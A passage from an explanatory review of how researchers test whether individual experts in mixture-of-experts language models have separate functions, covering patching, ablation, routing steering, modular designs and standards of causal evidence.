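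Expert 69 may rescue more simply because it has a high routing weight or a long output vector. On the 116 facts where it ran in the intact model, Lu and colleagues compared it with the selected expert whose routing weight was closest. Expert 69 still rescued 0.459 more. When they also scaled the two patches to the same length, the gap fell to 0.188, still well above zero (interval 0.119 to 0.259). They conclude that weight and length don't explain the advantage, but length evidently explains more than half of the 0.459 gap.

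In another control, expert 69's patch came from a different fact. The rescue disappeared (−0.032), so the patch carries information related to the fact and doesn't simply help any answer. That information could be about Virginia in particular or American places in general. Swapping patches only between facts of the same kind would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't describe doing this.

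The choice of expert was also stable. The procedure picked expert 69 in all 25 combinations of five data splits and five eligibility thresholds, and again when the researchers held out whole types of fact.

Even so, expert 69 is far from sufficient for recalling a fact. The noise reduced the true answer's lead by an average of 5.7 logits. Restoring the whole layer recovered about 16 per cent of that loss, and restoring expert 69 about 8 per cent. The patch made the true answer more probable in 67 per cent of cases, but never made it the model's top prediction.

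The expert's position in the model also limits the conclusion. Layer 44 is near the end of a 48-layer model, so earlier layers may already have written the answer into the residual stream. An expert's output in the intact run depends on the vector it receives, so an expert that only amplified an existing answer could pass all these tests. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify where the model stores a fact.

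### Two experts in Mixtral

Mixtral's expert 6 rescued less than the control expert, partly because the router selected it on only 83 of the 128 test facts in the intact model. On those 83 facts, its shortfall against the other selected expert was only 0.081, so the remaining 45 facts account for about 70 per cent of the total shortfall. Expert 6 shows no specificity with or without those 45 facts, but the evidence that it is worse than the other expert is weaker than the total shortfall suggests.

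Restoring both selected experts gave a rescue of 0.461, almost the same as restoring the layer, which is close to inevitable because the layer's output is the sum of theirs. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the selected pair with other pairs from the same layer. Its rescue was 0.303 higher than the average for eight randomly drawn pairs. For the 70 facts where noise had changed the router's selection, they also compared the selected pair with every other pair of experts that had been active in either the intact or the corrupted run. Its rescue was 0.176 higher than the average for those pairs. They conclude that the pair has specificity even though the single expert doesn't.

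The selected pair can easily beat random pairs, because restoring an expert that was inactive in both runs changes nothing. Suppose each selected expert rescues 0.23 alone, their effects add up, and noise doesn't change the selection. Of the 27 other possible pairs of eight experts, 15 contain neither selected expert and rescue nothing, and 12 contain one and rescue 0.23. The selected pair would beat the average of these by about 0.36, more than the observed 0.303, even with no interaction between the two experts. Comparing only experts that ran is fairer, but each alternative pair still leaves out at least one of the selected experts.

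These results show that Mixtral's contribution is spread over two experts. Lu and colleagues don't claim synergy between the two, and the results don't establish it.

### One expert or a set?

The contrast between the models is surprising, since one might expect a model that runs eight experts per token to spread a fact across more experts than one that runs two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 experts per layer may have narrower roles than Mixtral's 8. The models also differ in training data, tokenizer and much else, so this remains a guess. But the comparison does show that successfully patching a layer isn't enough to tell whether one expert or several are responsible.

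Whether a set is more than the sum of its members depends on the interaction between them. If *v* is the gain from restoring a set, the interaction between A and B is

$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B)$$

In the opening example, the interaction is 0 if the effects are additive, −2 if either expert alone is enough and +2 if both are needed. Only a positive interaction would make the pair a unit in the strong sense that the two experts do something together that they can't do separately.

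Some evidence suggests that experts overlap more than they complement each other. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared selected experts with rivals in six sparse models. The selected experts accounted for more of the remaining signal than their rivals did, but in all 39 comparisons this advantage shrank when the other experts the router had chosen were present. This result concerns the directions of vectors, though, and experts whose outputs overlap can still each be useful.

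Researchers can also divide the credit among a set's members. *SHAPE* (2026), a pruning method, does this with an approximation to the Shapley value, which averages what an expert adds to every possible combination of the others. For two experts,

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

Each expert has a Shapley value of 1 in all three arrangements in the opening example. This divides the credit fairly but doesn't show whether the experts are interchangeable or work only together. To find out, an experimenter needs the separate results for A, B and the pair.

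### Routing like English

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether boosting the experts a model uses for a task in English would improve its performance in other languages. They first gathered correlational evidence by running the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through four models. They measured how far each language's routing differed from English with a form of Jensen–Shannon divergence. Routing differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle.

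The models had better reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE but only −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, with Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE in between. With 12 languages, a correlation weaker than about 0.58 isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The amount of training data is also an obvious common cause. A language with more of it should have both better comprehension and more English-like internal vectors, which the router would then send to the same experts as English.

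To find experts to boost, Bandarkar and colleagues subtracted each expert's activation frequency on general English text from its frequency on English mathematics or medicine. Experts for which this difference exceeded a threshold, usually 0.3, counted as task experts. Experts that ran much more often in any other language than in English counted as multilingual experts. No expert belonged to both groups, which they call "very convincing" evidence that language and task skills are separate.

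The lack of overlap is less striking given how few experts pass the threshold. In gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 768 experts passed for mathematics and 63 for other languages. Two randomly chosen groups of those sizes would share no experts nearly half the time.

### Soft and hard steering

Bandarkar and colleagues boosted the task experts in two ways. Soft steering adds a fraction of the spread of the layer's router scores to expert *k*'s score:

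$$z_k' = z_k + \lambda\, s(z)$$

Here *s(z)* is the standard deviation of the layer's scores and λ was usually 0.5. Hard steering lifts the expert's score to the highest in the layer, plus a tiny random amount to break ties:

$$z_k' = \max(z) + \varepsilon$$

In an example with four experts, the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two run. Soft steering raises expert 3's score from 0 to about 0.6, which is still too low for selection, so nothing changes. Hard steering raises it to about 2, so expert 3 runs with the same weight as expert 1, and expert 2 drops out. Boosting one expert can therefore remove another, and the experimenter has to work out which change produced the effect.

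The table gives average accuracy (%) in languages other than English. MGSM is the set of school mathematics problems from the previous section, and the medical questions come from a multilingual version of MMLU.

| Model | Test | Experts boosted | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 22 | Soft | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | MGSM | 12 | Soft | 57.5 | 58.9 |
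| gpt-oss-20b | MGSM | 9 | Hard | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 23 | Hard | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | Medicine | 2 | Soft | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medicine | 6 | Soft | 63.8 | 64.5 |

The averages conceal large differences between languages. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on MGSM rose by 9.6 points in Swahili and fell by 2.8 in Chinese. In Qwen3, it rose by 4 points in Russian and fell by 4.4 in Thai. In English, where the models already use these experts, MGSM accuracy fell slightly in all three models.

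The gains came only from steering the middle layers. Steering slightly outside them made performance substantially worse, and also boosting multilingual experts in the first and last layers tended to cancel the gains. Suppressing experts never helped. Removing task experts from the middle layers, or multilingual experts from the early and late layers, caused a large drop in performance, while removing either type from the other layers did little harm. This supports a division between language and task processing by depth, although the paper gives no figures for the removal results.

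### How the settings were tuned

The researchers chose which layers to steer from their routing analysis, which is a reasonable safeguard. But they tuned the threshold, method and strength for each model, and the six rows of the table use several combinations. They don't describe a separate set of questions for this tuning. If they tuned on the test questions, the gains partly come from picking the best setting.

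That effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose steering had no real benefit but changed one answer in ten at random, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. Over MGSM's 2,500 non-English answers, the average would typically move by about 0.6 points, and the best of ten independent settings would show a gain of about 1 point. Most of the reported gains are between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The 2.6-point gain in gpt-oss-20b is harder to explain this way. All six gains are positive, but this is only weak evidence of a real benefit, because tuning each one separately would tend to make them all positive anyway.

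A steering experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose masking results appeared in the previous section, offers partial support. In Qwen3-30B-A3B's middle layers, they boosted experts that several languages share, giving a larger boost to those the model uses more in a chosen source language. Average accuracy on mathematics problems in six languages rose from 80.8 to 82.7 per cent with English as the source, and to 81.5 per cent with Chinese. Steering early or late layers reduced performance, as in the other study.

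With English as the source, Swahili's gain of 7.2 points accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. German, the closest relative of English in the test, gained nothing from English and 0.8 points from Chinese, even though Chen and colleagues argue that steering works best between related languages. They chose experts that are shared across languages, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues chose experts that are highly active on mathematics. If both choices give similar gains in the same model, it is unclear which property of the experts matters.

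Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, handled tuning better by keeping development questions separate from test questions. They labelled each sentence of a model's reasoning as planning, reflection or one of four other behaviours, and found the experts that ran more often during each. They used the development questions to choose which experts to steer, then compared them with random sets of the same size. In all 16 combinations of model and test, the best choice was to suppress planning experts, sometimes along with others. This shortened the models' output by a median of 30.4 per cent and never lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Random sets made the output longer in 14 of the 16 combinations.

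### Would other experts have done better?

Steering can only improve a model if the router sometimes fails to choose the best available experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* using counterfactual routing. They took a model's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the selected experts in one layer with another set of the same size, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probability of the solution's next token. They tried 32 alternative sets per token, which they drew by adding random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts.

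They used each token's average probability under the alternatives to class it as confident (above 90 per cent), ambiguous (50 to 90 per cent) or fragile (50 per cent or less). The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability with usual experts | Probability with best set | Usual experts are best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
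| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

On fragile tokens, some other set of experts would have raised the right token's probability by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Yoon and colleagues found gaps of 11.8 to 24.9 points in three other models.

They attribute this to how routers learn. The loss gives the router feedback only about experts that ran, so training never compares the chosen set with the sets the router did not choose for that token. Load balancing doesn't make this comparison either, because it depends only on how heavily each expert is used.

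The gap is partly due to hindsight, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the next token, which the router can't do. Even if sets differed only by luck, the best of them would look much better than the usual one. The usual experts would then be best about 3 per cent of the time and among the top ten about 30 per cent of the time. The actual figures for fragile tokens are 0.8 and 36.7 per cent, so the router's choice there looks ordinary. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the model's own token was a lucky draw.

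To see whether a router could find better sets in advance, they retrained only the last layer's router, on about 2,000 correct solutions, and tested the model on new competition problems. The chance of solving a problem within a given number of attempts rose slightly in both models, so better choices were available to some extent without changing any expert. But the improvement may not come from fragile tokens. On the original solutions, the right token's average probability in that group was 37.5 per cent before retraining and 35.0 per cent after, though the two groups don't contain exactly the same tokens.

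In *Awakening Dormant Experts*, Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) boosted experts that the router ranks low, a method they called "counterfactual routing". They measured how much the loss rose when they removed each expert from difficult tokens, scaled these increases to scores from 0 to 1 within each layer, and added a tenth of each expert's score to its routing probability. Factual accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 per cent on three benchmarks. The method also moves computation from some layers to others, so the boost may not account for the whole gain.

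Hu, Zhai and colleagues describe the boosted experts as specialists in rare facts. Their score can't show this, because an expert that matters for every kind of text would also score highly. The boost, up to 0.1, is also large compared with the average routing probability, which is less than 0.01 in a layer of 128 experts. It could therefore make the model use the same few experts on almost every token.

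### "Boosting it produces X, so the model uses it for X"

Successful steering invites the conclusion that the model normally uses the boosted expert for the behaviour. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Boosting the expert produces X.
2. The expert's own output is responsible, and boosting comparable experts wouldn't do the same.
3. The boosted output affects later layers in the way it normally does.
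4. Without boosting, the model gives the expert enough weight on X to matter.

Showing that boosting an expert produces a behaviour requires a test on new questions and a careful description of what changed. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing an attention head in a Qwen model lowered the score by 29 per cent, and that forcing one expert to run then recovered 85 per cent of the original score. If this means the score rose from 71 to 85 per cent of the original, the expert made up about half of the loss.

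The label "planning experts" can mislead. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng went back to 314 points where a model had already reached an answer, and generated the next passage with and without suppressing these experts. The model kept planning in both cases, but suppression affected which plan it made. With normal routing, its next plan was as likely to start a new line of checking as to wrap up (23 cases each). With the planning experts suppressed, 68 plans wrapped up and 11 started something new. Knowing only that these experts run during planning sentences would not have revealed this effect. Boosting experts for a behaviour did not reliably improve accuracy.

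To show that an improvement comes from the boosted expert's own output, researchers need to compare it with the effect of boosting other experts, partly because a boosted expert can displace one that was hurting performance. Bandarkar and colleagues report that random interventions generally reduced performance, but they give no figures for boosting the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers.

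Even a specific effect can come from a mechanism the model does not normally use. In an example from *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), input A produces the internal state (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the difference is due to the third coordinate. A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) is also (1, 1, 0), and copying it into B changes the output to 1, the same as for A. But the patch works through the second coordinate, which is zero in both normal runs. Hard steering carries a similar risk. In gpt-oss-20b, it forced experts to run on every token, although some had run on as few as 35 per cent of English mathematics tokens.

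The premise about normal use fails most clearly in the multilingual experiments. Boosting the model's English mathematics experts improved its Swahili mathematics, which the paper attributes to the model not using those experts enough in Swahili. The experiment is therefore evidence that these experts can help with Swahili mathematics and that the model normally underuses them. Yoon and colleagues' alternative sets show the same thing for single tokens. Joshi and colleagues draw the distinction more generally, writing that steering identifies a "control handle". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism.

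Patching an expert's own output avoids some of these problems. Lu and colleagues restored expert 69's contribution from the intact run, at its usual weight, so they didn't have to assume that the model normally runs the expert on those facts. But the other contributions were still corrupted, and later layers might respond differently to expert 69's contribution in that context. The patch also doesn't show whether the model needs expert 69. Removing the expert from the intact run would test that.

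## Models built to give experts separate functions

A negative test result on an ordinary model is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance which of its experts have separate functions. Five of the six expert families in Command A+ failed the stricter test of selectivity, perhaps because they aren't modular or because the test can't detect modular families. Some researchers have designed models whose experts are supposed to have separate functions, which gives them a good idea of what a causal test on these models should show.

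Designers choose how to train these models, but a model may not learn what they intended, so each expert's function is nearly known but not certain. Some designers assign each expert a role, while others only make it easier for experts to develop roles.

### Roles assigned in training

Training experts on labelled domains goes back at least to DEMix layers in 2022. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave experts roles modelled on four brain networks: language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. They started from small dense models, mainly versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and made four copies of every layer. Each expert is a whole transformer layer, including attention, and the router sends each token to one of the four.

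They first trained only the experts, on 3,055 worked examples. A language model had labelled each sentence with one of the four roles, and the label determined which expert processed it. They then froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the whole model on 939,000 examples without role labels. The experts' specialization largely persisted through this last stage, although nothing enforced it.

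Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert significantly reduced accuracy on every benchmark. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that this differs from human brains, where damage to the language network can leave reasoning intact. The router uses the language expert in early layers whatever the subject, so this expert resembles a shared expert that every task needs.

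The researchers also tried to find the experts with "localizers", tests that neuroscientists use to locate a brain network by comparing its activity on contrasting stimuli. The reasoning localizer correctly picked out the logic expert. The language localizer picked out the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The social localizer isolated the social expert poorly, though it did better in the larger model. This localizer used only 10 pairs of stimuli, compared with 240 for language, so it may have been too weak. The social expert may also have failed to learn its role.

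In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity in three existing sparse models into new experts that a developer could delete before release. They made the new experts by copying the eight experts in each layer whose activation frequency on hazardous text most exceeded their frequency on general text. They weakened the originals and trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the new experts and the router, while general text changed only the old experts and the router. After deleting the new experts, they used an existing unlearning method to remove hazardous knowledge from the rest of the model.

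The table compares the cleaned models with and without the new experts. The hazardous knowledge scores are percent accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Domain | WMDP, with | WMDP, without | MMLU, with | MMLU, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 61.9 | 29.6 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 71.0 | 33.6 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
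| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 46.5 | 28.2 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 52.8 | 26.3 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 38.9 | 29.4 | 72.5 | 71.9 |

The two versions of each model differ only in the new experts, so comparing them tests the effect of restoring those experts as well as removing them. Putting the biology experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its WMDP score by 48.4 points. Most of the damage from removal was limited to the targeted subject, but removing Gemma 4's cybersecurity experts cut both its cybersecurity score and its accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.5 points.

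Before the cleanup, removing the biology experts from Intern-S2 lowered its WMDP score only from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, so the model kept about 72 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. The cleanup then removed much of the knowledge that remained elsewhere in the model, and the effect of removing the experts grew from 15 points to 32. The earlier result is more useful for anyone testing ordinary models, because it shows that even experts trained to hold certain knowledge can look fairly unimportant while the rest of the model still has that knowledge too.

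As a control, Jin and colleagues removed eight random original experts per layer from Intern-S2 before the cleanup, which left its score at 78.9. This control has the same weakness as the random sets in Command A+, because eight random original experts would receive about 1 per cent of the routing weight on biology text, while the biology experts received 65 to 76 per cent across the three models.

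Jin and colleagues also report that further training restores much less of the hazardous knowledge under their method than under others. After 250 million tokens of fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 under their method and from 44.1 to 78.3 under the best rival method. But they deleted the new experts from their own model only after fine-tuning it, so the comparison doesn't test what would happen if somebody fine-tuned the released version, which lacks those experts.

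### Small experts with no assigned role

Another approach is to make experts so small that each has little room for unrelated functions. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer 262,144 experts. In one version, each expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves, so the experts share parts and aren't fully separate networks.

These experts had no assigned domains, so the researchers labelled them from routing. An expert counted as specialized in a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice that in any other domain. The researchers then deleted each domain's specialists. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on code, the table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programming problems the model could solve within 100 attempts.

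| Experts deleted | Target language | Average of the other five | Worst of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −1.1 | −2.9 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 | −3.5 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 | −5.3 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 | −3.1 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 | −3.0 |

Under the one-third rule used for Command A+, every family except JavaScript would pass, and JavaScript would fail by less than a tenth of a point. The two studies measure damage differently, but the separation is impressive, especially between languages that share so much. Routing was therefore a good guide to function in this model, although the table does not compare these results with the effect of deleting other experts that run equally often on the same language.

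The results on MMLU are weaker. Across 14 subject areas, deleting an area's experts lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in that area and 0.2 points elsewhere. The drop in the target area was 5.5 points for chemistry but only 0.8 for law. Models of this size scored only about 34 or 35 per cent before any deletion, and guessing scores 25, so accuracy had little room to fall.

Park and colleagues also chose experts to delete by how strongly their routing scores correlated with toxic output. Deleting 4.1 per cent of all experts cut the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77, with no change in average benchmark performance. Deleting 14.4 per cent cut it to 0.56 and lowered benchmark performance by about one point.

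Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made each expert about as simple as a network can be. Their rank-1 experts compute

$$E_i(h) = u_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(d_i \cdot h)$$

Here *h* is the token's vector, and *d_i* and *u_i* are learned directions. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The expert measures how far *h* points along *d_i* and adds a multiple of *u_i* to the residual stream, so the logit lens can translate the expert's whole output direction at once. One expert in layer 7 promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

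Ternovtsii and Bilak call experts that are each built to have a single direction "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has a single meaning. But this design doesn't guarantee a single meaning, because one direction can promote many unrelated words. When they inspected all 8,192 experts, they judged about 15 per cent to be clear specialists and 65 per cent to be moderately polysemantic.

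The router is also easy to inspect. It converts each token into a vector of 64 numbers and selects the experts whose 64-number vectors, called centroids, point in the most similar directions. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers. Each layer has 1,024 experts and uses at most 12 of them per token.

### Four interventions and one control

Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on these experts in four ways. In the first, they zeroed the expert with the highest routing weight. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent.

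They also steered the model by moving a token's routing vector towards an expert's centroid. Steering towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321 per cent over 44 prompts, and the probability rose on 98 per cent of them. For place names, the median rise was 56 per cent over 39 prompts. These effects can't be attributed to one expert alone, because moving the vector changes its similarity to every centroid in the layer. In one test, steering towards only the time expert raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent. The gain fell to 41 per cent when they also steered towards a place expert in the same layer, but was still 513 per cent when the added expert was in another layer.

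A third intervention blocked the router from selecting one expert. The table shows the relative change in the probability of words in the expert's category on prompts relevant to that category.

| Category | Labelled expert blocked | Random expert blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Place | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connectives such as "Moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

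The random control would almost certainly show no effect. At most 12 of 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random expert would be active on only about 1 per cent of tokens, and blocking an inactive expert changes nothing. Ternovtsii and Bilak give the same reason for the small effect of blocking the number and connective experts, which the router rarely selected on the test prompts. Rare selection explains the zeros in the control column equally well.

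A more informative control would block another expert that was active on the same prompts, preferably one with a similar routing weight. In the zeroing results, removing the highest-weighted expert in layer 6 changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.162, compared with 0.139 for blocking the time expert in layer 4. The time expert's overall effect was therefore not unusually large for an active expert. It is still unclear whether removing other active experts would lower the probability of time words as much.

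In the last intervention, Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the place expert's output direction with another. This cut the probability of place names on relevant prompts by 45.8 per cent, about twice the fall when they blocked the expert. One possible reason is that the new direction added misleading information, while blocking let another expert take the slot. The replacement had no effect on control prompts, but again, it couldn't have had one if the router didn't select the expert on those prompts.

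All these models were trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that the results extend to models with billions of parameters, more varied training text or full-sized experts.

### The same test on a modular model and its ordinary twin

The most useful comparison involves two models that differ only in how they were trained to route. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained both on a trillion tokens. Each has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. In EMO, all tokens from a document must choose their experts from the same pool, which consists of the *d* experts with the highest average routing probability over the document's *T* tokens:

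$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Here *p_t* is the router's softmax for token *t*, and *d* varies randomly between documents. Most documents cover one subject, so this encourages the experts used for that subject to work as a group, without subject labels. Load balancing has to cover many documents at once because balancing over small batches works against this grouping.

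For each model, the researchers found the experts it used most on a small sample from a subject such as physics, deleted the rest, and tested the model on that subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. The full models score about 42 or 43 per cent on MMLU, where guessing scores 25, so the 15-point loss removed most of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing.

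EMO has an advantage in this test because it was trained with restricted pools of experts, while the ordinary model had never run with experts missing. However, the gap remained after Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned the reduced models. Performance with randomly chosen subsets also fell quickly to chance, so it matters which experts remain. EMO's training did little harm to its overall performance, though the full model scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on school mathematics problems (12.0 per cent against 13.9).

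This experiment shows that a small group of EMO's experts, with the rest of the network, is enough to handle a subject. It doesn't show that the group is necessary, or that deleting it would leave performance on other subjects unharmed.

Park and colleagues also compared Monet with an ordinary sparse model, OLMoE, but on less equal terms. No expert in OLMoE met their rule for specialization, so for each subject they deleted the expert activated most often. Performance fell across many subjects, as one would expect when the deleted expert was chosen only for how often it was activated.

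### Do ordinary models have such experts?

One argument for extending these results to ordinary models is that the designs may only strengthen an existing division. Before Jin and colleagues began moving knowledge, their copied experts already received 17 to 27 per cent of the routing weight on biology text, depending on the model. Under even routing they would receive about 3 per cent in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and about 6 per cent in Gemma 4, which has fewer experts. Monet's experts developed separate roles without anybody assigning them. Ternovtsii and Bilak also found comparable steering effects with an ordinary linear router. Ordinary models now have many more experts than they used to, with 896 per layer in Kimi K3.

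Each of these points has a weakness. The biology experts' initial share is routing specialization, which doesn't establish a separate function. Monet's experts are far smaller than those in any ordinary model, and Ternovtsii and Bilak's linear-router model still had rank-1 experts. When AlKhamissi and colleagues confined their experts to feed-forward networks, as ordinary models do, clear specialization did not appear at some model sizes.

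The strongest evidence against the extension comes from an ordinary model with the same architecture and training text as EMO. The same test found much less separation by subject in that model, though it may still have functional specialization of another kind. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by their routing, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health and US politics, while the ordinary model's groups matched categories such as prepositions and proper names. A test that deletes experts by subject could miss an expert that the model needs for prepositions.

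The models designed for separation show that experts can have largely separate functions and that removal tests can detect this when the separation is large. They give little reason to expect the same separation by subject in an ordinarily trained model.

These models are also only a partial check on the tests. The brain-inspired model runs one expert per token, so no other selected expert can compensate when that one is removed, whereas in Command A+ seven others might. A test that detects a 30-point drop may still miss the small effects that seem typical of single experts in ordinary models.

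A good test must also give a negative result when experts have no separate functions. A freshly upcycled model would be a useful check because its experts are still identical.

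## What an adequate causal test must include

A company that wants to shrink a model and an auditor who has to certify it as safe may disagree about whether the same ablation is enough evidence, and both can be right, because they need it to support different claims. Researchers have defended three standards for causal tests of a model's parts. The loosest requires only that an experimenter can predict an intervention's effect. A stricter one requires selective effects that survive changes in how researchers measure them, and the strictest requires an account of the mechanism.

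### Predicting the effect

Joshi and colleagues describe a recent movement called pragmatic interpretability, which judges research on a model's internals by success on well-chosen practical tasks. This standard suits pruning well. A company that deletes experts to run a cheap translation service needs the translations to stay good, and it can check that on new text. A theory of what each expert does might not help. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, cites evidence that the components such methods identify are not always the best places to edit a model.

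The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) also supports this standard. He argues that an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. The relation it describes must stay stable under some range of interventions, but we don't need to know the mechanism behind it. On this view, "removing these experts raises the loss on Arabic" is a causal explanation, although it may hold under only a narrow range of interventions.

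Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and steering that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. This objection is weak for the translation service, which can sample the text its customers send, but much stronger for an auditor, who can't sample the prompts that an attacker will write next year.

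### Selective effects that hold up

The claim "this expert handles Arabic" implies that the expert does so across corpora, measures of performance and operators (ways of intervening, such as zeroing or masking), so a result from one combination of these is too narrow to support it. This is the best argument for the standard that Salomone and colleagues applied to Command A+, where only the Arabic family passed their stricter rule.

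Work on circuits also suggests that the effect of a knockout can depend on what replaces the original values. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components that supposedly carries out one task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random ones. For two circuits in GPT-2, one of which completes a range of years with a later year, they found that knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. This anomaly occurred when they replaced internal values with those from a similar prompt, and disappeared when they used zeros instead.

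No effect holds under every change of measurement, however, and some changes alter the question being tested. If an expert helps a model predict the wording of programming problems but not solve them, measures of these two abilities will disagree, and researchers should narrow the claim. They should therefore decide in advance which corpora and measures the claim is meant to cover.

### The mechanism

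Evidence that a model depends selectively on an expert for closing brackets wouldn't explain how the model keeps track of open ones. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect. An account of an expert's mechanism would cover what the expert receives, what it computes and how the rest of the model uses the result. Its main advantage is that it predicts untested cases. For example, if the chain can track only three open brackets, the model should fail at four.

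The philosopher Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the overall behaviour, and starting the behaviour should change the part. Stopping someone's heart stops them from reading, but reading hardly changes what the heart does, which is one reason not to count the heart as part of the reading mechanism. The super experts in Qwen3 resemble the heart because the model needs them for almost everything and they respond to the first token whatever the subject. Routing evidence can meet the second half of the test, for example if an expert starts to run when an experimenter adds an open bracket to a prompt.

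Researchers can state claims about mechanisms more exactly by using causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the researcher hypothesizes that one vector stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 1, then copies that vector from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 12, which is 9 from the second run plus 3 from the first. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

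Mueller and colleagues point out that this method requires researchers to anticipate the mechanism, and that the same causal graph can fit several different verbal explanations. A successful swap therefore supports an algorithm but does not rule out others that would fit as well.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The three standards conflict only if they are meant for the same claim. The table lists claims from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs. Each claim also needs the evidence listed in the rows above it.

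| Claim about an expert | Additional evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It is selected for X | Routing on new text, with controls for particular words | Whether its output matters |
| It writes something related to X | Its output on a fair sample of the tokens it processes | Whether the model uses that output |
| The model depends on it for X | A rise in loss on X when an experimenter removes it | Whether everything else suffers equally |
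| The model depends on it selectively for X | Small effects on other text, and larger effects on X than equally active experts have | Whether another expert could do the same job |
| It is functionally specialized for X | Failure of other experts to replace it, on several corpora and measures | How it works |
| It is part of the mechanism for X | Swaps that show what information it receives and passes on | Whether other routes also produce X |
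| It is the mechanism for X | Evidence that no other route produces X | Behaviour on kinds of input nobody has tested |

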